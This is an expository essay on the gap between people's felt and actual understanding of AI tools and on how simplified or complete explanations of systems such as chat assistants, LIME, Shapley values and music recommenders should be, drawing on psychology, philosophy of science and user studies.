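# Perceived and actual understanding of AI tools, and how much detail explanations should contain

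## Feeling that one understands and being able to explain

People who use a chat assistant every day often say they know how it works. If a friend asks them to explain, they may say only that it has read most of the internet and predicts the next word. Both statements are roughly true, but the friend still wouldn't know why the same question can get two different answers, or whether a given answer came from a web search.

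In 2002, psychologists began to measure the gap between how well people feel they understand something and how well they can show that they do, using objects such as zippers and can openers. Researchers have since applied the method to AI systems. The gap affects how much an explanation of an AI tool should say. Some writers think a short, simplified explanation is enough. Others want explanations that let users predict what the tool will do, and still others would base trust on test results without requiring any understanding of the tool.

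### Terms

*Perceived understanding* is how well a person says they understand a system, usually rated on a five- or seven-point scale. *Actual understanding* is the ability to explain how the system works or predict its output in a new case. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), an essay on explanation in science, makes the same distinction between understanding and the sense of understanding, and treats the ability to answer what-if questions as evidence of actual understanding. For a chat assistant, one such question is what would happen to an answer if the user asked again in a new conversation.

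*Trust* is a person's belief that they can depend on a system's outputs, and researchers usually measure it with a rating too. *Reliance* is acting on an output, whether or not the person says they trust it. An accountant who calls chat assistants unreliable but pastes their figures into a report relies on them without trusting them. Reliance is *appropriate* when the person accepts the system's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Someone who accepts every output from a tool that is right nine times in ten will be right just as often, but will catch none of its errors.

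A *local explanation* describes why a system gave one output, for instance which facts in an application led a model to refuse a loan. A *global explanation* describes how the system behaves in general. "It predicts the next word" is a very short global explanation. It is sound, meaning that it is true, but it is not very complete, because it covers little of the system. Soundness and completeness can vary separately.

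### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, introduced the *illusion of explanatory depth* in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). This is people's tendency to rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than after. In the first experiment, sixteen Yale students began by learning to use a seven-point scale. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a worked example about a crossbow, with pictures, to show what kind of explanation a person at level 1, 4 or 7 could give.

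*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, which had to show how each step causes the next, and then rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again on the same scale.

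The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Many participants expressed "genuine surprise and new humility", as Rozenblit and Keil put it (quoted in Discover's *The Brain Has a Blind Spot for 'Unknown Unknowns'*). When Wilson repeated the experiment at Lehigh University, 69 students rated their understanding of twelve household devices and explained six of them. Their average rating across all twelve fell from 4.12 to 3.40. The students had started near the middle of the scale, so even those who claimed only a moderate understanding found that they had less. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

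Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, and each bears a little differently on software.

People confuse what they can see with what they remember. When a bicycle or a can opener is in front of them, they can work out much of the mechanism by looking at the parts, and they assume they already knew it. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of understanding strongest where the working parts are visible. A chat assistant has no visible parts, so this confusion may contribute less to the illusion there, unless users think the text on the screen shows how the assistant works.

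People also mistake knowing the names and purposes of parts for understanding the mechanism. Someone who knows that a car has a transmission, and that it changes the gears, feels a real flash of insight and mistakes it for a deeper understanding than they have. Knowing the terms "neural network" and "training data" may have the same effect. Ordinary English makes the confusion easier. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a daily user of a chat assistant who rates their understanding a 6 may be accurately rating how well they know how to use it.

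People find it hard to check in advance whether they can explain something fully, because an explanation has no clear end. A recipe ends when the pasta is cooked, and a story has an ending that the teller either remembers or does not. But an explanation of how a zipper works can stop at the slider or go on to the shape of the teeth and the stiffness of the metal.

The remaining cause is lack of practice. People often tell stories and give directions, and they notice when they cannot finish. They rarely have to give a full causal explanation, so they have few failures to learn from.

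The last two causes fit another finding of the 2002 paper, that people overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the effect was narrower than general overconfidence, but later work has made that conclusion less certain.

### What a falling rating shows

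The usual explanation for the drop in ratings is that people who try to explain a zipper find gaps in their knowledge of zippers and correct their estimate. If so, only their rating for zippers should change. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) with a small change to the procedure. Participants rated six items, explained one, and then re-rated all six. The second and third experiments added a control group that typed out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The first two experiments used only devices, while the third mixed zippers and speedometers with snow, earthquakes, trade with China and immigration.

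The average ratings of Meyers and colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 7, were these:

| Experiment | What people re-rated | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item they had explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The five other items | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The item they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The five other items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
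| 3 | The item they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | The five other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things, even unrelated ones, at least as much as it lowered their rating for the thing they explained. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher and their understanding of everything else lower.

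Ratings also fell in the control group, which copied out a description of a bedroom, a task that could not expose gaps in anyone's knowledge of sewing machines. In the second experiment, this drop was about half as large as the one among people who wrote explanations. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who are asked the same question twice may think they exaggerated the first time, or may simply use the extra time to reconsider. They also considered whether writing an explanation makes people interpret "understanding" more strictly. To guard against this, they specified before both ratings that understanding meant being able to give the full causal chain, and ratings still fell.

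Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues put all the second ratings on one page, which encourages people to compare the items and make their ratings consistent. In Wilson's own experiment the devices appeared one at a time, and ratings of the unexplained devices still fell further than ratings of the explained ones. Page layout therefore cannot fully explain why ratings of unexplained devices fall, but the order of tasks in Wilson's experiment may also have affected the results. Students re-rated each explained device right after explaining it, but re-rated the unexplained devices only at the end, after struggling to explain six others. In a second experiment, with 133 students, ratings of the explained devices had risen slightly after a week but were still below their initial level.

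A University of Waterloo thesis from the same research group, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, covers six experiments. The first three appear to be those in the 2023 paper. The other three show the illusion for the plots of familiar films, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little, but again none for common procedures. When procedures were among the items in the mixed design, the illusion disappeared altogether, which suggests that the size of a drop depends partly on what else is in the questionnaire.

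The thesis also contains the best evidence that some of the drop reflects a specific gap. It used ChatGPT to score the quality of participants' written explanations and compared the scores with their ratings. The further a person's explanation fell short of their claimed understanding, the more they lowered their rating, but only for the item they had explained. Wilson found something similar by counting causal links by hand. In the first experiment, students whose explanations contained fewer links lowered their ratings of those devices more, but the quality of their explanations did not predict the change for the other devices. The thesis therefore proposes a "two-effects" model, in which a failed explanation shows people a gap in what they know about that one thing and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things.

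Suppose a user rates their understanding of a chat assistant at 5, tries to explain how it works, and then lowers the rating to 4. The drop may combine a newly discovered gap in their understanding of chat assistants, a general loss of confidence, and the effect of being asked twice. The two ratings alone can't show how much each contributed, and the second is not necessarily more accurate than the first. To show a gap specific to chat assistants, a study needs a group that rates twice without explaining, some unrelated items for comparison, and, most importantly, a direct score of what the person can explain or predict. The same caution applies to studies of AI, beginning with the experiment in which Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied the illusion of explanatory depth using a model that assessed loans.

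### What a chat assistant does

Scoring an explanation requires a correct account to compare it with. A chat assistant runs on a large language model, which processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, which starts with predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Developers then train the model further on example replies and on judgements of which replies are better, so that it tends to answer a question where the raw model might only have continued it. Many assistants can also use tools. The model produces a request to search the web or run code, and other software carries it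 out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

A user who says "it predicts the next word" is right about the central computation. But that explanation doesn't answer a friend who asks why the same question gets different replies, or whether the assistant can look things up. Sampling is one reason the replies differ, and an assistant can look things up only if it has a search tool.

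### The tool, the subject and the single answer

Someone who knows this account understands something about the tool. This is different from understanding a subject they learned through the tool, and from being confident that a particular answer is right. A student who asks an assistant about inflation may come away able to explain inflation well without knowing how the assistant produced its text. An engineer who builds language models may know the computation in detail and still be wrong to believe a model's answer about a minor medieval king.

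People can feel that they understand a subject better just because they know that others understand it. In experiments by the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman and a colleague, volunteers read short descriptions of invented phenomena. They rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, by 2.10 to 1.90 in one experiment reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. The difference is small, but the descriptions didn't include any explanation that could justify it. Keil told The Brown Daily Herald's *Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge* (2017) that people also confuse what they know with what they could find on the internet, and that searching is enough to make them feel they understand more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends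 the point to questions that people ask an AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. These findings concern how well people understand a subject, not how well they understand the search engine or assistant. One could test that understanding by asking a student to explain inflation, for example, without using either tool.

People's confidence in a single answer can change a lot without either kind of understanding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could answer "I don't know" or leave a blank. The researchers chose questions that an AI assistant nearly always got wrong, and let some participants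 consult it.

In the first experiment, participants without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live assistant had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies and got 44% and 3%. The next experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, people who worked alone got 28% of the answers right and reported an average confidence of 29.6, while people with the assistant got 10% right and reported 75.9. Participants rated their confidence even on questions they declined to answer, which lowers the average for people working alone, but not by enough to explain the gap. They declined 17% of the questions, and even if all of those ratings had been zero, their average for the questions they did answer would have been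 only about 36.

When participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer, they consulted the assistant a little less often and got 17% right, compared with 10% without payment. Their confidence barely changed, at 73.5. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it. With no money at stake, they declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice and 35% when they did not.

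Marcoccia and colleagues never explained to participants how the assistant worked, or asked them to explain it. Confidence rose by about 46 points because an answer was available. Asking users "how sure are you?" therefore doesn't measure their understanding of the tool, and a high rating doesn't show that an explanation has succeeded.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how often assistants mislead people. The researchers chose the model, Step 3.5 Flash, because it was easy to build into the survey. Three stronger models they tried (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who deferred to the model cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because it was unreliable. But the participants did not know that. They never saw the model's name, and anyone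 whose everyday assistant is usually right had some reason to expect the same of this one. No one has yet tested whether mostly correct advice reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent.

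## The case for short, simplified explanations

Someone who asks a chat assistant to plan a week of dinners doesn't need to know about tokens or sampling. A sentence or two on what the assistant does may be enough, even if part of it is false. The strongest version of the case for short explanations is that a fuller and more accurate account would leave most users understanding less.

A long explanation could waste a reader's time. Less obviously, true details could also reduce the reader's understanding. Support for this second claim comes partly from psychologists who study what people want to know when they ask why, and partly from philosophers of science, who have long had to explain why good theories contain false assumptions.

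### What people want to know when they ask why

Computer scientists who build explanations for AI systems usually go by their own sense of what a good explanation is. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys over 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the *foil*. They also rarely expect a complete list of causes, and pick one or two as the explanation.

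Suppose a chat assistant quotes last year's train fare and the user asks why. The implied comparison, or foil, is this year's fare. A full causal account would cover the training text, the model's numerical weights, the wording of the question and the random draw of each token, but most of these would have been the same if the assistant had given the right fare. The difference is that it would have searched the web. "It answered without searching" is therefore a good explanation, and adding the other causes would only make it harder to notice.

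If the user had wondered why the assistant gave any fare at all instead of saying it had no current figure, the same sentence would help little. The explanation would have to mention the later stage of training, which makes the assistant tend to answer questions. The explainer therefore has to know or guess which foil the user has in mind. Miller describes explanation as part of a conversation, in which speakers fit what they say to what they think the listener believes. Someone writing a help page can't do that and has to choose one foil for everybody.

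The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found a related preference in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007). Volunteers diagnosed aliens whose two symptoms could come from one disease or from two separate ones. They tended to choose the single disease, and needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose two instead.

These findings describe what people accept as an explanation, which isn't always what they should accept. Lombrozo's volunteers favored the simpler diagnosis more than the odds justified, and Miller notes that biases affect which causes people pick. Miller also focused on explanations of particular events. The findings therefore support giving one or two causes in a local explanation, such as why the fare was wrong, but offer little guidance on how short a global explanation of the assistant can be.

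### False assumptions that help

Besides omitting causes, an explainer can simplify by including something false. In *True Enough*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin (2004) called the useful cases *felicitous falsehoods*. They depart from the facts but draw attention to features they share with the facts. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists not only may neglect some details, but should.

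The usual example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and exerted no forces on each other. No such gas exists. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide (about 44 grams) at 40°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.028 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 1.024, so the false assumptions change the answer by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, they give about 51 and 42 atmospheres, and the ideal gas law is no longer good enough.

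Physicists also have a formula, the virial equation, that they can make as precise as they like by adding terms:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

For an ideal gas, the left-hand side equals exactly 1. Physicists could use this equation for every gas and ignore the later terms when they are tiny, but Elgin thinks the extra detail, though true, would mislead people and reduce their understanding. Listeners assume that a speaker mentions things because they are relevant, so a student who sees the extra terms will wonder what they are for. The short law also makes it clear that the forces between molecules hardly matter at low pressure, which the long one obscures.

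Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, argues that the best explanation drops every detail it can while the remaining facts still lead to the result by a connected set of causal routes. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates this with Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs bought at midday. The explanation can leave out the time of purchase, because Sam would be ill whatever time it was. But "Sam either ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" leaves out too much, because it combines two unconnected ways of falling ill.

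The same test applies to false assumptions. An economist who explains why four neighbouring petrol stations charge the same price may assume that drivers can learn every price at no cost. On Weatherson's reading of Strevens, "no cost" means a cost too small to matter to the question being asked. That assumption would ruin an explanation of why the stations put up such big price signs.

Elgin and Strevens disagree about whether the falsehood itself contributes to understanding. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. On that view, a false assumption can show that a factor is irrelevant, but the explanation itself must be true. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, sides with Elgin, because some patterns in a complicated world show up only in a partly false picture. But Potochnik distinguishes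 the false assumption from the account that scientists build with it. The ideal gas law assumes that a gas consists of points that exert no forces, which is true of no gas, but the law still has to be roughly right about real gases. Both sides require some accuracy, which matters more to someone writing a help page than the point on which they disagree.

*Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues that many good models distort most features of the things they represent, so nobody can divide them neatly into accurate and inaccurate parts. If so, checking a simplified explanation one omission at a time won't always work, and one also has to check what people conclude from the whole explanation.

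### Simplified explanations of AI models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) applied this reasoning to LIME, a 2016 method for explaining the decisions of classifiers, such as models that label images or assess loans. To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME makes many copies of the application, changes details such as salary or debt, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports which features matter most in that equation.

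Critics call the result a rationalisation because the linear equation works nothing like the neural network and sometimes gives a different output. One group of critics said it gives users only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher agrees that the equation has both faults but points out that the ideal gas law has them too. The law misdescribes how molecules behave and its predictions are imperfect, but students who learn it still understand gases better.

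Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its equation is simple enough to follow, and it flags unimportant features by setting their influence to zero. It also focuses on small changes to an application, which are the ones an applicant might manage to make. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier separating wolves from huskies was using the snow in the pictures. That explanation left out nearly everything about the network, but it let developers foresee that the classifier would fail on other sets of images.

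Fleisher argues only that a simple and partly false explanation can in principle give real understanding. Different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, and Fleisher leaves open how often they currently succeed. On the definition Fleisher adopts, people understand when they accept an explanation and can use the causal information in it, and an "aha!" feeling does not count as understanding. The argument therefore does not support short explanations that users like but cannot use.

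### Leaving the mechanism to experts

Even a good simplification takes time to learn, and people depend on too many things to learn about all of them. Frank Keil, who described the illusion of explanatory depth with Rozenblit, argued in *Folkscience* (2003) that people get by with a sparse framework of expectations about how things work and an ability to judge who knows more. Lutz and Keil found in *Early Understanding of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2002) that even preschool children could often judge whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about something.

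On this view, a driver can get by with a vague idea of how brakes work, provided they notice when the brakes feel wrong and know who can fix them. A user of a chat assistant might likewise leave understanding how it works to its developers. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) notes in *SIDEs* that patients, too, commonly trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it.

The comparison with cars is weak in one respect. A mechanic can open the bonnet and find the fault, but Fleisher observes that the developers of a deep neural network may not know why it does what it does, even though they know how its units work, how the units connect and how the training went. They can tell a user whether an assistant has a search tool, but there may be no expert who knows why it gave one answer and not another.

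A user who sensibly leaves the details to experts may also come away with the impression of knowing them, as Sloman's experiments suggest.

### Why every usable explanation leaves something out

Explainers may have to simplify when a system is large enough. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that decides on mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all hundred facts and every weight would be a copy of the model, and no applicant would learn much from it. An explanation that named only the top one or two facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and a decision based on the top facts alone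 could have been different.

Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument from data compression. An explanation that is shorter than the model but keeps everything relevant amounts to lossless compression of the model. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones (four of two digits, two of one digit and the empty string), so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter version. In general, there are 2ᴺ strings of length N and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no lossless method can shorten them all.

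This argument shows only that some possible models resist compression, and a network that has learned regular patterns from its data is far from a random string. The argument also depends on counting every lost detail as an error. An explanation that named two of the hundred facts would be good by Strevens's test if those two settled the decision whatever the other 98 were. Still, no person can follow billions of weights, so anyone who explains a large language model has to decide what to drop.

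That decision is hard in practice. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) is about software that identifies fake reviews. Explanations faithful to the model risked seeming opaque or arbitrary to users, while those shaped by how people normally explain things seemed useful and persuasive but could be only loosely connected to what the model had done.

Yampolskiy compares the problem to telling a small child where babies come from. A parent may say that a seed and an egg join together, or that a stork brings babies. Both answers are short enough for the child, but only the first is a simplified version of the truth.

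### Telling a simplification from a deception

Sullivan agrees that false assumptions can help, and looks for a way to distinguish the helpful ones from the misleading ones. One example is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the assumption did not last. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, but the forces between molecules make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin gas, whereas the distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to how much of the pollution comes from roads.

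Sullivan therefore asks whether an explanation distorts only what makes no difference. One check is to remove from the input the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. The explanation passes if b(X − Y) = b(X), where b is the model, X is the full set of features and Y is any group of supposedly irrelevant ones. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run this check.

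Another check is whether the explanation gives the same outputs as the model for every input. In a 2019 comparison, the best method approached 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower. Researchers have also built models for which explanations from LIME and a similar method, SHAP, hid the most important feature. Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that explanations should aim to work like the ideal gas law, but concludes that these methods probably distort things that do make a difference.

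What an explanation may leave out also depends on its purpose. A bank might tell a rejected applicant to pay off some debt because doing so would reverse the decision. If the applicant's gender had counted for more than the debt, the advice would still be useful, but it would deceive an applicant who took it as the reason for the refusal. Sullivan recommends making clear to applicants that it is advice.

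The audience has to recognise that an explanation is simplified. Physicists know where the ideal gas law is inaccurate. Elgin gives the example of diagrams that draw the Earth's orbit as a long ellipse, although the real orbit is nearly a circle. Readers can correctly learn from such a diagram that the orbit is an ellipse, but they will get its shape wrong if they think the diagram is drawn to scale. Fleisher's defence of LIME depends on similar knowledge, because users have to know that a zero means a feature is unimportant and should not be taken literally. Many users of AI tools know too little about machine learning to interpret the zero this way.

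The explanation "it predicts the next word" passes Sullivan's test for some questions. A user can work out from it that a fluent answer could still be wrong, and the details of sampling would not change that conclusion. The explanation fails the test for other questions, such as why replies to the same question differ, and the user gets no hint that something is missing.

Users may not notice the omission, because a simple explanation can feel complete. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is true. Trout traced much of that feeling to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that one could have foreseen it. If Trout is right, users' satisfaction with a short explanation is poor evidence that it left out only irrelevant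 details. Developers who judge explanations by user satisfaction may even favor the wrong ones, since they can choose whichever explanation users find most agreeable. Sullivan suggests that user studies ask people what they think an explanation is for and what its limits are.

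## The case for explanations full enough to predict the system

A user can be satisfied with a short explanation and still be wrong about what the tool will do next. On a stricter view, an explanation succeeds only if its reader can correctly predict what the system will do in new cases, so it must include everything needed to make those predictions, even if that makes it long.

The main argument for this view is that people use explanations to decide what to do. A user who knows that an assistant can quote an out-of-date train fare when it answers without searching the web will ask it to search, while one who knows only that it "predicts the next word" may not discover the error until they buy the ticket. In 2012, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues explained to people how a music recommender worked, and those who came to understand it better also controlled it better.

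The first explanation people receive may also be hard to correct. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of software that predicted whether office workers were available. When the software's behavior contradicted users' *mental models*, their working pictures of how it behaved and why, they often found a way to fit the behavior in. If that is common, a vague or misleading explanation could do harm that experience with the tool won't undo.

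### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues took the terms *soundness* and *completeness* from formal logic. A perfectly sound explanation contains "nothing but the truth" about a system, and a perfectly complete one contains "the whole truth".

Suppose an email filter has two rules. One holds back any message that contains a link and comes from an unknown sender, and the other holds back any message with a very large attachment. The explanation "It holds back very large attachments" is sound but incomplete, so a reader would not expect the filter to stop a stranger's link. The explanation "It holds back unknown senders and very large attachments" is more complete because it mentions both rules, but it is less sound. A reader would wrongly expect the filter to stop a two-line note with no link from a new neighbour. The reader needs both rules in full to predict what happens to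 every message.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for methods of explaining AI models, uses "completeness" in a slightly different sense, to mean how well an explanation of one case carries over to similar cases. Anyone who uses a local explanation to predict a system relies on this.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

The 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately, though the system was a music recommender, not a language model. Participants named five artists they liked. The software found the 15 people with the most similar listening among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and took 20 more artists from them. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Each tree ran a series of checks on features such as tempo and loudness, then voted on whether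 the participant would like a song.

Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The four versions differed as follows:

| Version | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Flow chart of the whole process | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
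| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No | 4 |
| Complete but less sound | One feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the software had picked it. Participants also filled in a questionnaire at the end. Their score was the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect statements, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

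Kulesza and colleagues found that people given the fullest explanation, which was both sound and complete, got three of the four highest scores, while most of those given the medium one scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. People given the complete but less sound explanation had the second-highest average score. Those given either complete explanation named more features that the recommender used (5.5 each, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3).

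Explanations that were sound but incomplete helped little. On the final questionnaire, only people given the sound and complete version correctly described how the software chose songs. Those given the sound but incomplete version saw the same kind of song sheets but no flow chart, and their scores were among the worst. One of them said she was still trying to understand the sheet.

Completeness also affected whether participants found the explanations worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues asked them how demanding and frustrating the work was, and whether it was worth the time. People with the two complete versions reported the best balance of benefit against effort and frustration. For the complete but less sound version, this balance was more than three times as favourable as for the medium version or the sound but incomplete one.

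However, three of the four people who received that version gave the lowest trust ratings in the experiment. "Trust" here means believing that the explanations were accurate and left out nothing important, not that the recommendations were good. One person couldn't see why the sheet kept mentioning loudness but never energy or anything else. Participants who received the sound and complete version mostly gave the highest ratings, and their trust was justified.

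With four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could change the order of the groups. The scoring may also have disadvantaged the medium group. Participants lost a point for saying that the software followed a single path through a decision tree, although the medium version showed only one tree. Kulesza and colleagues counted statements about the recommender but did not ask anyone to predict which song it would choose. The experiment therefore supports fuller explanations as a way to improve people's descriptions of a system, but does not show whether they also improve predictions.

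Even the fullest explanation left misunderstandings. Every participant had a complete list of the features the recommender used, but at some point each of them thought it had other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics.

### An exact explanation that misleads

Some explanations don't help people predict a system even though every number in them is correct. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay a loan. It gives a risk of 10% unless the applicant has a large debt and has also recently changed jobs, in which case it gives 50%.

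Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide an output fairly among the inputs that produced it. To calculate them here, one starts with an applicant who has neither fact, adds the facts one at a time in each possible order, and averages the change that each fact makes:

- If A comes first, adding A leaves the risk at 10%, a change of 0 points. Adding B then raises it to 50%, a change of 40.
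- If B comes first, adding B changes nothing. Adding A then raises the risk by 40 points.

The value for A is therefore (0 + 40)/2 = 20 points, and B gets 20 by the same calculation. The explanation adds up exactly, since 10 + 20 + 20 = 50.

Paying off the debt would bring the risk down to 10%, but an applicant who reads that the debt added 20 points will naturally conclude that the risk would fall only to 30%. If the bank lends to anyone below 25%, the applicant may decide that paying off the debt is pointless, even though it would secure the loan.

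Two quite different models would produce the same explanation for this applicant:

| Facts present | Risk if both facts are needed | Risk if each fact adds 20 points | Risk if either fact is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| B only | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values of A and B | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |

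In the last model, paying off the debt would not lower the risk, because the job change alone keeps it at 50%. Nobody could tell from the two Shapley values which model the bank uses. The values divide the extra 40 points between the debt and the job change, but most applicants want to know what would happen if one fact changed.

The explanation "the risk is 50% if both facts are present and 10% otherwise" is about as short as the Shapley explanation, and it lets the applicant predict all four cases. A real model with a hundred inputs would need far more than one sentence, but the example shows that an explanation of any length can fail because it has the wrong content.

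### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers can check for such failures by asking people to predict outputs. In *forward prediction*, people study some explanations and then say what the system will do with a new input. For the bank's model, they might see an applicant who has the debt but not the new job, and estimate the risk. In *"what if" prediction*, they see one input with its output and say how the output would change if part of the input were different. They might see an applicant with the debt, the new job and a 50% risk, and estimate the risk without the debt. Someone who assumed that each fact always adds its Shapley value to the risk would wrongly answer 30% to both questions.

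Sokol and Flach describe asking people a series of "what if" questions as one way to measure whether they can reproduce a system's reasoning. Loan models, like the one Chromik and colleagues used, suit such questions because the inputs are few and easy to change.

A good test needs a comparison without the explanation, because people can guess many outputs anyway. If they predict 80% of outputs correctly with an explanation and 78% without it, the explanation has added at most 2 percentage points. Participants also have to predict what the system will do, including its mistakes, rather than give the answer they think is right.

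### Language models explaining their own answers

A chat assistant can explain its own answers, which seems an easy way to give users as much detail as they want, but its explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether these explanations still help people predict the model's behavior.

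The human participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Only in the second phase did they also see GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The explanations were either step-by-step reasoning given before the answer or justifications given after it.

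Hong and Roth used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely. The other four changed the original question in specific ways, such as replacing a word ("Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?") or changing a quantity ("Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?").

With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy was 6 percentage points, on follow-ups that added background facts to the question. On follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 2 points. On the hardest follow-ups, which reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

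Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a criterion that also applies to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's next answer and could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

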